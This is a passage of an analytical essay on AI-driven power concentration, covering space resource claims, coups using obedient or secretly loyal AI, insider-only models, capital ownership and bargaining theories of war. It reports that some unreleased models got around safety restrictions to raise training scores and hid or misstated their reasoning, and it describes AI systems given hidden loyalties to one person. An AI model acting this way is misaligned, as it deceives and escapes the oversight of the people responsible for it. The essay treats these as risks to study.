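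Keeping others out of distant star systems would be harder in one respect, because launching probes would take little of the sun's energy. The same paper calculates that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the sun's output. A country with only 1% of that output could therefore supply the energy in under two hours, and could compete for other star systems if it had the technology and left in time. Whoever left first would have the advantage, since nobody could easily overtake probes moving that fast, and the advantage would last if settled systems proved easy to defend.

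### Whether rivals would allow it

Other governments can make the same calculations, which is the best reason to doubt that one country would end up with 90%. Davidson accepts that countries which foresaw their own domination might not let the leader take everything. They could send their own machines sooner, which would bring the shares closer to proportional, though racing may use up some of the resources. They could also threaten the leader's launch sites and factories, which would all be on Earth at first. A group of countries with 40% of world output and nuclear weapons could make that threat serious without having to win a war.

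Other countries would have to act early, however, because when something keeps doubling, almost all of the growth comes at the end. Seven doublings before the leader had claimed everything, it would hold less than 1% of the total, and other countries might see only a successful mining business. They would have seven years left if the leader's holdings doubled every year, but only seven months if they doubled every month, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

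The leader could also give other countries a reason not to interfere. Davidson suggests that it might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that seizing resources in space need not make anyone poorer in absolute terms. A government that values extra resources less the more it has might give up most of the solar system in exchange for a rich and secure Earth, but one that values every unit of resources equally would see this as losing nearly everything. Both would have to consider whether the leader would keep its promise once it was too strong for anyone to enforce it.

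### What the law allows

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if exclusive grabs clearly broke international law. As of 2026, the law is not that clear. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, to which the United States, Russia and China all belong, bars any nation from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. But it does not specify who owns ice mined from the Moon. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) traces a wave of national mining laws to this ambiguity.

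The United States legislated first, with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. According to Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková's *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026), the act promotes the right of American citizens to recover space resources commercially while disclaiming sovereignty or exclusive rights over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017. Supporters often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison works for small amounts, but asteroids don't replenish as fish stocks can, so a company that mined an entire asteroid would own all of it without ever having claimed it. Similarly, a country that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would own only the collectors, but they would shade any others farther out.

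In April 2020 an American executive order stated that the United States does not view space as a global commons. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, likened the order to past seizures of territory. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, followed in October. More than fifty countries have signed them, but Russia and China have not. The signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where others should give notice and coordinate before they operate. A zone is supposed to be temporary, be no larger than the activity requires, and leave everyone free access to the rest of the Moon. But the best sites near the lunar south pole are few and small. They are on ridges in almost constant sunlight, close to craters that probably hold ice. Whoever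 built on one first could keep others off it for as long as the work went on.

The Orbital Estimate podcast episode *The Moon Without Ownership* predicts that the Moon will stay legally unowned while safety zones, relay networks and supply depots determine who can get to it. That seems a fair reading of where the rules are heading. Attempts to write clearer rules have moved slowly. The United Nations committee on outer space set up a working group on space resources in 2021, after some delegations objected that existing law was sufficient and that new rules might hinder innovation. The group has produced no binding agreement.

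Vague rules may benefit a country that did not write them. *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition* (Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Participants thought it increasingly likely that China would put people on the Moon by 2030 and that the United States would return a year or two later. They were glad that the Outer Space Treaty had survived, though some expected countries to test it as their abilities grew, and they saw a need for a clear legal order on the Moon. If China arrived first, it could choose its site before the United States did, and American officials would find it awkward to object to a Chinese safety zone.

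### Who can get there now

Few organisations can reach orbit regularly. *American Dynamism*, by the investment firm a16z, counts 14 that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, of which six were Chinese, four were American and four were from elsewhere. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes SpaceX, one of the four American organisations, as dominating the launch sector and warns that the American government could come to rely on it too much.

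SpaceX leads largely because its launches cost it less. The consultant Tim Farrar, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Dominates the Space Economy, But Might That Change?* (2026), estimates that the company spends about $20 million per launch on its own satellites and charges outside customers about $70 million. Amazon has committed more than $10 billion to launches for its rival network, and Farrar thinks SpaceX could launch the same mass for about $2 billion. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, had about 10,000 satellites in April 2026. The European Space Agency counted about 15,800 working satellites that November, so SpaceX operates well over half of them.

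In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million more. They would carry AI chips and run on sunlight. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the plan a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". SpaceX also asked to be exempt from the usual deadlines for launching the satellites.

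The FCC approved part of SpaceX's request on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The decision covers backup radio links for satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, but SpaceX must file more documents before using orbits above 600 kilometres, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The company must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation in 2035, half in 2038 and all in 2040, or it could lose the authorisation. SpaceX expects to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

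It is doubtful that SpaceX can build anything close to a million satellites. Libnanews' *SpaceX* calculates that if the company launched nothing until the first deadline, it would then have to add almost 137 satellites a day to meet the second. The whole world put just over 4,000 payloads into orbit in 2025, or about 11 a day.

Even the full constellation would use almost none of the sun's output. El Español's *Startups con más de 800 millones invertidos compiten con Musk y Bezos* (2026) puts the power of each server at about 220 kilowatts. A million of them would use 220 gigawatts, which is more than 200 times the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre but less than a million-billionth of what the sun puts out. SpaceX stands to gain a strong position in the low orbits, and experience in building and launching at a scale nobody else has tried. It has no exclusive right to those orbits, and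 Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Jeff Bezos, applied in March for a network of up to 51,600 satellites and is still waiting for an answer. But every satellite makes the same orbits more crowded for whoever comes next, and foreign governments have little say. As Libnanews points out, they can refuse ground stations and object to radio interference, but they cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead, and no operator has to compensate others for the fuel they burn dodging its satellites.

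SpaceX needs licences from the American government, which relies on the company for its access to space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compares SpaceX with the chartered trading companies through which European states once expanded overseas. In its summary of the paper, the Bennett School (2026) argues that no American administration has a strong incentive to curb SpaceX, because that would slow the country down in its race with China, and that Britain was slow to restrain the East India Company for the same reason. Britain took over the company's territories only in 1858, a century after the company had begun to conquer them.

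### The line of 1494

European powers have twice agreed on how to divide land that they treated as unclaimed, although people already lived on nearly all of it. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain could claim new lands to the west and Portugal those to the east, but neither had seen most of the land they were dividing.

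The shares depended on who was ahead at sea, not on overall strength. Portugal had perhaps a million people, far fewer than Spain or France, but received half of the non-Christian world on paper because its sailors were ahead. France and England could not yet compete at sea and received nothing.

Spain and Portugal mostly kept the peace with each other. They skirmished in the 1520s over the Moluccas, or Spice Islands. The treaty had drawn no line on that side of the globe, and nobody could measure longitude well enough to determine whose territory the islands were in. In 1529 Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats. Settlers in Brazil pushed far past the treaty line over the next two centuries, and in 1750 the two crowns abandoned it and agreed that each should keep roughly what it occupied.

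Countries outside the agreement never accepted it. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. Once the Dutch, English and French had the ships, they took much of what the treaty had given to Spain and Portugal. The Dutch drove the Portuguese from most of the Moluccas from 1605 onwards and held part of Brazil for 24 years. Claims that existed only on paper therefore lasted only while the excluded powers were weak. But Spain and Portugal kept most of their territory on the American mainland until the 1820s because they had settled it, and most people there still speak Spanish or Portuguese.

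The people who suffered most had no part in the bargain. The native population of the Americas fell by perhaps 80 to 90% in the century and a half after 1492, mostly from disease but also from war and forced labour. Slave traders later shipped nearly five million Africans to Brazil alone.

### The rules of 1885

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, delegates from thirteen European states (counting the Ottoman Empire) and the United States discussed Africa with no African ruler present. They agreed that a power taking new land on the coast must notify the others and exercise authority there, but they did not draw most of the map. The FCC's deadlines work similarly, since SpaceX must use its allowance or risk losing it. Such a rule stops anyone from claiming a continent just by planting a flag, but it also gives everyone a reason to hurry. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa when the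 scramble began and about nine-tenths by 1914.

Strength did not determine how Africa was divided either. King Leopold II of Belgium personally acquired the Congo, a territory more than 70 times the size of his kingdom, partly because each large power preferred a weak owner to a strong rival. Germany had the largest industrial economy in continental Europe by 1914 but held far less of Africa than France did.

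For thirty years the western European powers settled their quarrels over Africa without going to war with each other. Britain and France came close in 1898, when their expeditions met at Fashoda on the Nile, but the French withdrew and the two governments agreed on a boundary the next year. Italy did fight the Ottoman Empire, taking Libya in a war of 1911–12. The peace among the western European powers ended in 1914, when war broke out in Europe for mainly European reasons. The fighting spread to the colonies, and Germany lost all of its own. Most of the remaining claims ended between 1956 and 1975, less than a century after the Berlin Conference, although the new African states kept nearly all the borders.

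As in the Americas, the main claimants could avoid harming one another partly because the harm fell on others. Estimates of deaths under Leopold's rule in the Congo range from about one million to more than ten million, and nobody can narrow that range much because no one had counted the population beforehand. In South West Africa, German troops killed well over half of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908.

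No one is known to live on the Moon or the asteroids, so dividing up space would not dispossess any inhabitants. The losers would be countries that could not yet launch anything and everyone born after the claims were settled. Those countries might also find it harder to challenge the division than the Dutch did. Amsterdam had a century to grow rich on trade and shipping while Spain and Portugal held their colonies. If most future wealth came from the claimed resources, a country without any would have few other ways to grow rich.

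## How a few people could control a leading state or company

If the United States outgrew the rest of the world, its people would still disagree about how to use the gains. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all the others, and adds that this country might become unstable internally. A small group that wanted to rule it would have to overcome resistance from voters, courts, employees and rivals within the elite. The main reason to think the group could succeed is that AI may take over the work of people who have so far been able to refuse to cooperate.

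### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. Most of the army declined to fight them, and the elected government fled. But officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water, electricity and trains. Kapp had enough soldiers, but he could not run the country without the cooperation of officials and workers, and he gave up after four days.

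Lawful projects depend on cooperation too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours, and anyone running something that large has to persuade the workers that it is at least acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described labour as leverage that nobody can confiscate, even if they lock the worker up. Billionaires find it hard to turn money into unlimited labour because people have particular skills, dislike some tasks, work together badly in very large numbers and take years to raise. By contrast, an AI workforce could grow as fast as its owner could buy computing power.

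AI would also make refusals less independent. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. If copies of one AI system fill all twenty posts, they will probably all make the same choice, so if the system has the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is about 90%. But if developers had reliably trained the system to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse at once, which no human army can be counted on to do. Replacing people therefore removes this check on a coup only if the replacements obey whoever is in charge.

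Governments also depend on their people for money. Healthy, contented citizens do more work and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. 80,000 Hours worries that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to many workers who could easily organise. This suggests that democracy might retreat if workers lost that power.

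Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. AI might put the means of serious damage, such as engineered viruses, within reach of many more people, and a society might find a less dangerous version of this power that gave everyone a say. They compare this to the way people took up going to the gym after their jobs stopped keeping them fit. A reader replied that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have a motive to reduce or confine its population. The objection seems right. Trammell and Patel show that economic usefulness is not the only possible source of power, but they have not found a replacement that most people would want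 to rely on.

### Seizing power deliberately

80,000 Hours describes three ways plotters might gain control of automated armed forces. A head of state could insist that developers train military AI to obey him personally instead of the law. An executive at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person. Each generation of AI would pass this loyalty on when it helped build the next. Hackers could also take over many systems at once. The force might not have to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

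These plans can work only if the armed forces have automated so much that the remaining humans cannot stop the machines, and if nobody discovers the plot in time to prevent it. Discovery is a serious danger for the plotters because nearly everyone would want to stop them, including most of today's powerful people, who would lose their positions.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and that is a good reason for doubt. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end it, partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. Elections and courts protected the country because people chose to respect them. A court has no troops of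 its own, so in a state run by machines its rulings would matter only if the machines followed them.

Competition among AI companies could provide another protection. If a government bought its systems from three developers, a secret loyalty in one developer's models would not reach the others, and its rivals would have a commercial interest in exposing it. This works only while the three developers' models are similarly capable. Hadshar fears that a company with a large lead would become one of the only suppliers. Competition also does little to stop a head of state who openly demands personal loyalty, since he can demand it from every supplier. In Hadshar's version of that scenario, AI has already replaced many of the officials who would have objected, and nobody has given the AI systems a way to report wrongdoing.

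All of this would take time. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. Armies and ministries change slowly even by the standards of large organisations. They might keep soldiers and officials for decades after AI could do the work, so those people could still refuse to take part and legislatures would have time to write rules. This argument is persuasive for a coup that relies on existing forces, though a war could greatly speed up automation. It is less persuasive for a company that uses its own models, because the company needs nobody else's permission to adopt them, and the legislatures and courts that might restrain it are slow too.

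### Keeping the strongest AI for insiders

A company could gain great influence without a coup by keeping its best AI system for itself. Hadshar suggests thinking of AI systems as workers, in which case a few organisations would become 10 or 100 times larger while the others stayed the same size. The larger organisations could analyse problems more deeply, strike better bargains and turn public opinion against their opponents. The people in charge would gain control only if their private system was far better than anything available to others, the lead lasted, and they could direct the system without interference from employees or the government.

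Evidence that leading companies have much stronger models than they sell improved considerably in 2026. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and work as an agent, and that Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. The jump was smaller than the one the company had made earlier in the year. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to sell the model widely but initially limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

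The gap seems to have grown by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said AI's capabilities were increasingly outpacing humans' ability to control it. Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, describes both companies' unreleased models as far more capable than their public ones. Most of this comes from unnamed insiders, but the models' mathematical results are public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and that OpenAI used an unreleased model of its own to help prove results for hundreds of other problems.

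The employees were mainly worried about safety, and some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse but also give insiders exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Business Today mentions a compromise in which companies offer advanced systems through business and scientific applications without releasing their full capabilities. Outsiders would benefit from the models' work, but the company would still decide what they could use the models for.

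The same reports give a reason to doubt that insiders could use these models to take control. Researchers had not found reliable ways to control how the models behaved in tests. Some models got around safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. An executive who cannot tell whether a model is following instructions would take an enormous risk by using it to seize a country. If the problem remained unsolved, the models might escape everyone's control, including the executive's. Better methods of control would make the models safer but also more useful to a would-be ruler.

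Competition between laboratories is the best protection against one company's monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI both have powerful unreleased models, so neither is the only leader. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and keeping its best product off the market is expensive for a company that has to show investors growing sales. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public ones, though further behind the private ones. But two or three companies with similar models could still leave everyone else far behind, and if automated research made progress fast enough, even a lead of a few months might be decisive.

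Some rivals may also face new rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned American policymakers about the dangers of powerful open-weight models, and notes that companies that keep their weights private stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those that don't. Researchers and start-ups replied that competition and scientific progress depend on broad access. The two companies may well be right about the dangers, and OpenAI also signed the July letter against restrictions on open models. Still, such restrictions would remove one of the main ways outsiders can keep up.

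### What the laboratories have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers: each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent committee of its board receive both sets of findings and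 see that the company fixes any problems. The Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular method of testing.

The White House announced deadlines after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

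These commitments could make secret loyalties harder to hide, since a competent auditor might look for them. They are less useful against an executive who openly gives improper orders to an obedient model, because the controls mostly concern models that do dangerous things or get into computer systems unexpectedly. The board would be the main check on such an executive, and boards vary in independence. Each company also chooses its own auditor. A more direct safeguard would be a rule that required several people to approve any very large use of an internal model and gave an outsider a record of it.

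### Owning the capital once labour earns little

The owners of AI and robots could also gain control lawfully, by becoming very rich while everyone else lost their wages. Trammell and Patel develop this argument from the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his account, only wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt this growth. They think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated capital, there were too few workers to use their machines, so the return on each unit of capital fell and wages rose. Robots that need no human workers would end this correction.

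The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace workers. In a standard model where σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per worker then rises 16-fold. Capital's share falls to about 3% if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 67% if σ is 2. Most estimates of σ today are below one. In practice, labour-saving inventions have let each worker use more machines, and capital's share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40%. Trammell and Patel expect that AI will push σ above one and that capital's share will eventually approach 100%.

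Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will approach 100%. If σ is 2, as in the second case above, capital per worker would have to rise about 40,000-fold before capital earned 99% of income. People would keep investing until then only if the return on a new machine covered both its loss of value and the reward they require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at around 3% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as newer models make it obsolete, so the return would have to stay above 33% forever. Otherwise capital's share might settle at 70 or 80%.

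Returns could start far above that level. A robot that paid for itself in six months, for example, would earn about 200% a year. But nobody can show that returns would stay high once land or energy became scarce, so Albrecht is right that AI easily replacing workers is not enough to bring capital's share of income close to 100%. This matters politically because workers could still strike if they earned a fifth of all income by doing jobs machines could not, while a strike would achieve nothing in the world Trammell and Patel describe.

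Whether a high capital share of income would put a few people in charge depends on who owns the capital. In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Private companies, which small investors usually cannot buy into, have increased their share of corporate capital from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ownership is very unequal, but the richest 1% still includes more than a million households with different interests and politics.

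Capital ownership would narrow to a few people only if some fortunes kept outgrowing the others. Trammell and Patel give several reasons why they might. Large investors can get into the best private deals. If AI founded companies, new human founders would no longer displace old fortunes. Families could also use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money. Even so, if one person owned 1% of all capital, and that fortune grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 15%, it would take about 108 years to reach half of the total. Capital ownership alone therefore looks like the slowest way for a handful of people to gain control, though it could matter sooner by funding one of the faster ways.

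Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give another reason ownership could end up in fewer hands. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a journalist or researcher in a competitive market struggles to charge for it, while a company with enough capital and computing power can profit from everyone's information at once. AI makes this easier. They propose that producers of information bargain as a group over its use in AI. They doubt that open models would solve the problem, because making money from an open model also takes capital.

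The people who held this wealth would then have to turn it into political control. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where parties use large technology companies' AI to help choose their candidates. The AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most people might be richer than they are now and see little reason to object. They might also find it hard to tell what was happening if the same companies' AI supplied their news and advice.

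Taxation is the obvious remedy, and Trammell and Patel think automation would in some ways make it easier. A government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But capital can move abroad, and higher returns let it move faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and all new investment then goes to the other. If returns are 5% a year, the country with lower taxes will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this will take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax on capital that rises with wealth, though they admit it would be hard to negotiate.

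Albrecht replies that even a global tax would hurt workers, because investors would save less and build fewer machines, which would lower wages. This objection is strong while most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages become a smaller part of their income. It is also more about workers' earnings than about who holds power, and a tax that fell mainly on the largest fortunes could still stop a few owners from becoming far richer than everyone else. But the tax would have to spread ownership as well as income. If the state took over the capital and paid everyone an allowance, whoever controlled the state would control nearly everything, and a coup would become more tempting.

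One of the essay's readers suggested that AI systems might end up owning most of the capital themselves, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors. Today's rich would then lose control along with everyone else.

### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The experts ranked power centralisation fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the top three at 3.49. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

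On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. This estimate covers more than a few people taking over a country. The category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

The experts' estimates are more useful for comparing risks than for judging the size of any one risk. With practical, affordable countermeasures, their estimate fell from 18% to 11% for power centralisation, but from 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. One participant thought power centralisation was so persistent because the organisations developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits.

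## Why powerful parties fight when sharing would leave both better off

A country that expected rivals to outgrow it, or to shut it out of space, might attack while it still had a chance of winning. But both sides would suffer losses in a war, and however small those losses, some peaceful division would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. A good explanation of war has to show why the two sides fail to agree on such a division.

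### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 100, that A has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 70 minus 10, or 60, from war, and B can expect 30 minus 10, or 20. A will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 60, and B will accept any deal that gives A no more than 80. Both sides do better with any division between those limits than they would by fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' losses from fighting as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB. Greater strength moves the range in A's favour, and larger losses from fighting make it wider.

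For parties with linear values, the range of divisions that both prefer to war depends only on how large the war's losses are relative to the prize. A war that destroyed the equivalent of a tenth of a disputed province for each side might destroy only a millionth of the solar system's resources, so the range would be very narrow if they were bargaining over space. The range is wider when each party values additional resources less the more it already has. In the earlier example of an even fight over 100 units with no damage, two such parties would both accept any division that gave each of them between 25 and 75 units.

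Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while others die, though he thinks both are important in practice. He asks whether sensible governments that bear all the losses of war would still fight, and finds that they might.

### Private information

Negotiators can miss the range of deals that both sides prefer to war if each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. If A and B were both certain of victory, each would expect 90 from war, and no division of 100 can give both of them 90. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can trust the other's claims. Proving a claim may also weaken the side that makes it. Japan could not have shown Russia in 1904 how it planned to win without helping Russia to stop it.

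A side may knowingly risk war to get a better deal. In Fearon's model, A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, each is equally likely to win a war, and war would cost A 10. A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 40, with every figure equally likely. B will always accept a demand of 50. If A demands 65 instead, B fights whenever its cost is below 15, which happens 37.5% of the time, but B accepts often enough to raise A's average payoff from 50 to about 56.

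AI may make it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. Oscar Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but not which algorithms run on it or what they can do. Capabilities are even harder to judge when developers keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, though well-placed spies would help.

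Missing information can't fully explain why parties fight. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) observes that enemies in a long civil war keep fighting even after learning a great deal about each other, and that Britain fought in 1939 after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Governments always hide things from one another but seldom fight, so explaining why a particular dispute led to war is rather like explaining why a coin landed heads.

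### Prizes that nobody can divide

If a prize has to go entirely to one side, like a throne or control of a singleton (a world order with one agency at the top), there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon thought this rarely explained wars, because governments can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters or take turns. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to share out construction contracts.

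Powell showed that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. Suppose A and B could fight over a prize worth 100, in a war that A would have a 60% chance of winning and that would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. War is then worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Even parties that enjoy gambling would prefer the lottery, since it offers the same gamble without the damage. But the loser could still go to war, so each side needs some assurance that the other would accept the result. World domination would be especially hard to settle this way, because the loser would have to disarm and could never resist the winner again.

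### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit all sides now but at least one of them can't be held to it later. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no one to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 100. Whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning everything, and fighting leaves each side 10 worse off. Each side can expect an average of 60 from attacking first, so each needs at least 60 to keep the peace, and no division of 100 gives both that much. A cyberweapon that could disable a country's forces, but only if it took them by surprise, might create this situation. Fearon doubted that surprise alone had caused many wars. European armies believed strongly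 in striking first in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

Concessions can create the same problem if the thing conceded is a source of strength. Fearon later showed that one side can hand over such a source gradually without causing a war, so long as each step changes the odds of winning only slightly. Powell calculated that war between patient states is guaranteed if a single step raises the receiver's chance of winning by at least d/(1−d), where d is the fraction of what they share that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. By this reasoning, AI chips are fairly safe to bargain over, because a seller can ship a few thousand at a time and can stop at any point. A frontier model is more dangerous, because a single copy of its weights gives the receiver the whole model at once.

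### When power is about to shift

The commitment problem that applies most directly to AI arises when one side expects to become much weaker. That side may start a preventive war to stop its rival from pulling ahead.

Suppose two sides share an income of 100 a year forever. The declining side's chance of winning a war is p1 this year and a lower p2 in every later year. War would permanently destroy a fraction d of the income and give the winner the rest. Both sides give each year δ times the weight of the year before, where δ is a little less than 1, so this year counts for 1−δ of the total and all later years together count for δ.

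If the declining side fights now, it can expect p1(1−d) of the income. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is everything. From next year on, the rival could get (1−p2)(1−d) by fighting and will accept no less. In Powell's version of the model the declining side makes the offers, so it offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, which is d + p2(1−d). It therefore fights if

p1(1−d) > (1−δ) + δ[d + p2(1−d)].

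Suppose p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, and war destroys 20%. Fighting now is worth 48 a year to the declining side. Waiting gives it at most 100 this year and 28 in every later year, equivalent to about 32 a year. So it attacks, although a permanent split that gave it between 48 and 68 a year would leave both sides better off than war. The rising side would willingly promise such a split today. But next year it could get 72 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with less.

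With these chances of winning, the declining side fights unless war destroys more than about 31% of the income. The table lists the threshold for other declines that start from a 60% chance of winning.

| Chance of winning next year | Fights unless war destroys more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 0% | 35% |

A weaker country has less to gain from fighting. If its chance of winning was going to fall from 20% to zero, it would fight only if war destroyed less than about 13%.

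In this model, the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even though nobody is mistaken or malicious. As Fearon stresses, the declining side need not expect an attack.

The 31% figure depends on who gets the savings when the two sides avoid a later war. In Powell's version, the declining side gets all of them. In Fearon's, the rising side makes the demands and keeps the savings, and with the same numbers the declining side fights unless war destroys more than about 90%. If the rising side could fight next year without destroying anything, as a decisive strategic advantage might nearly allow, avoiding that war would save nothing and the threshold would be about 76%. A country that expects to fall behind therefore has much less reason to attack now if it can still do serious damage later. A nuclear arsenal that remained usable, for example, would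 protect its share.

The speed of the decline matters because a side that rises slowly has time to pay in advance. Suppose war would destroy 20% and the fall from 60% to 10% happened in equal yearly steps. The rising side could give the declining side all the income until the fall was complete. The declining side would then do better by waiting if the fall took seven years or more, but would still attack if it took six or fewer. An economy that doubled every few months would leave hardly any time for such payments.

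### Fighting to end a rivalry

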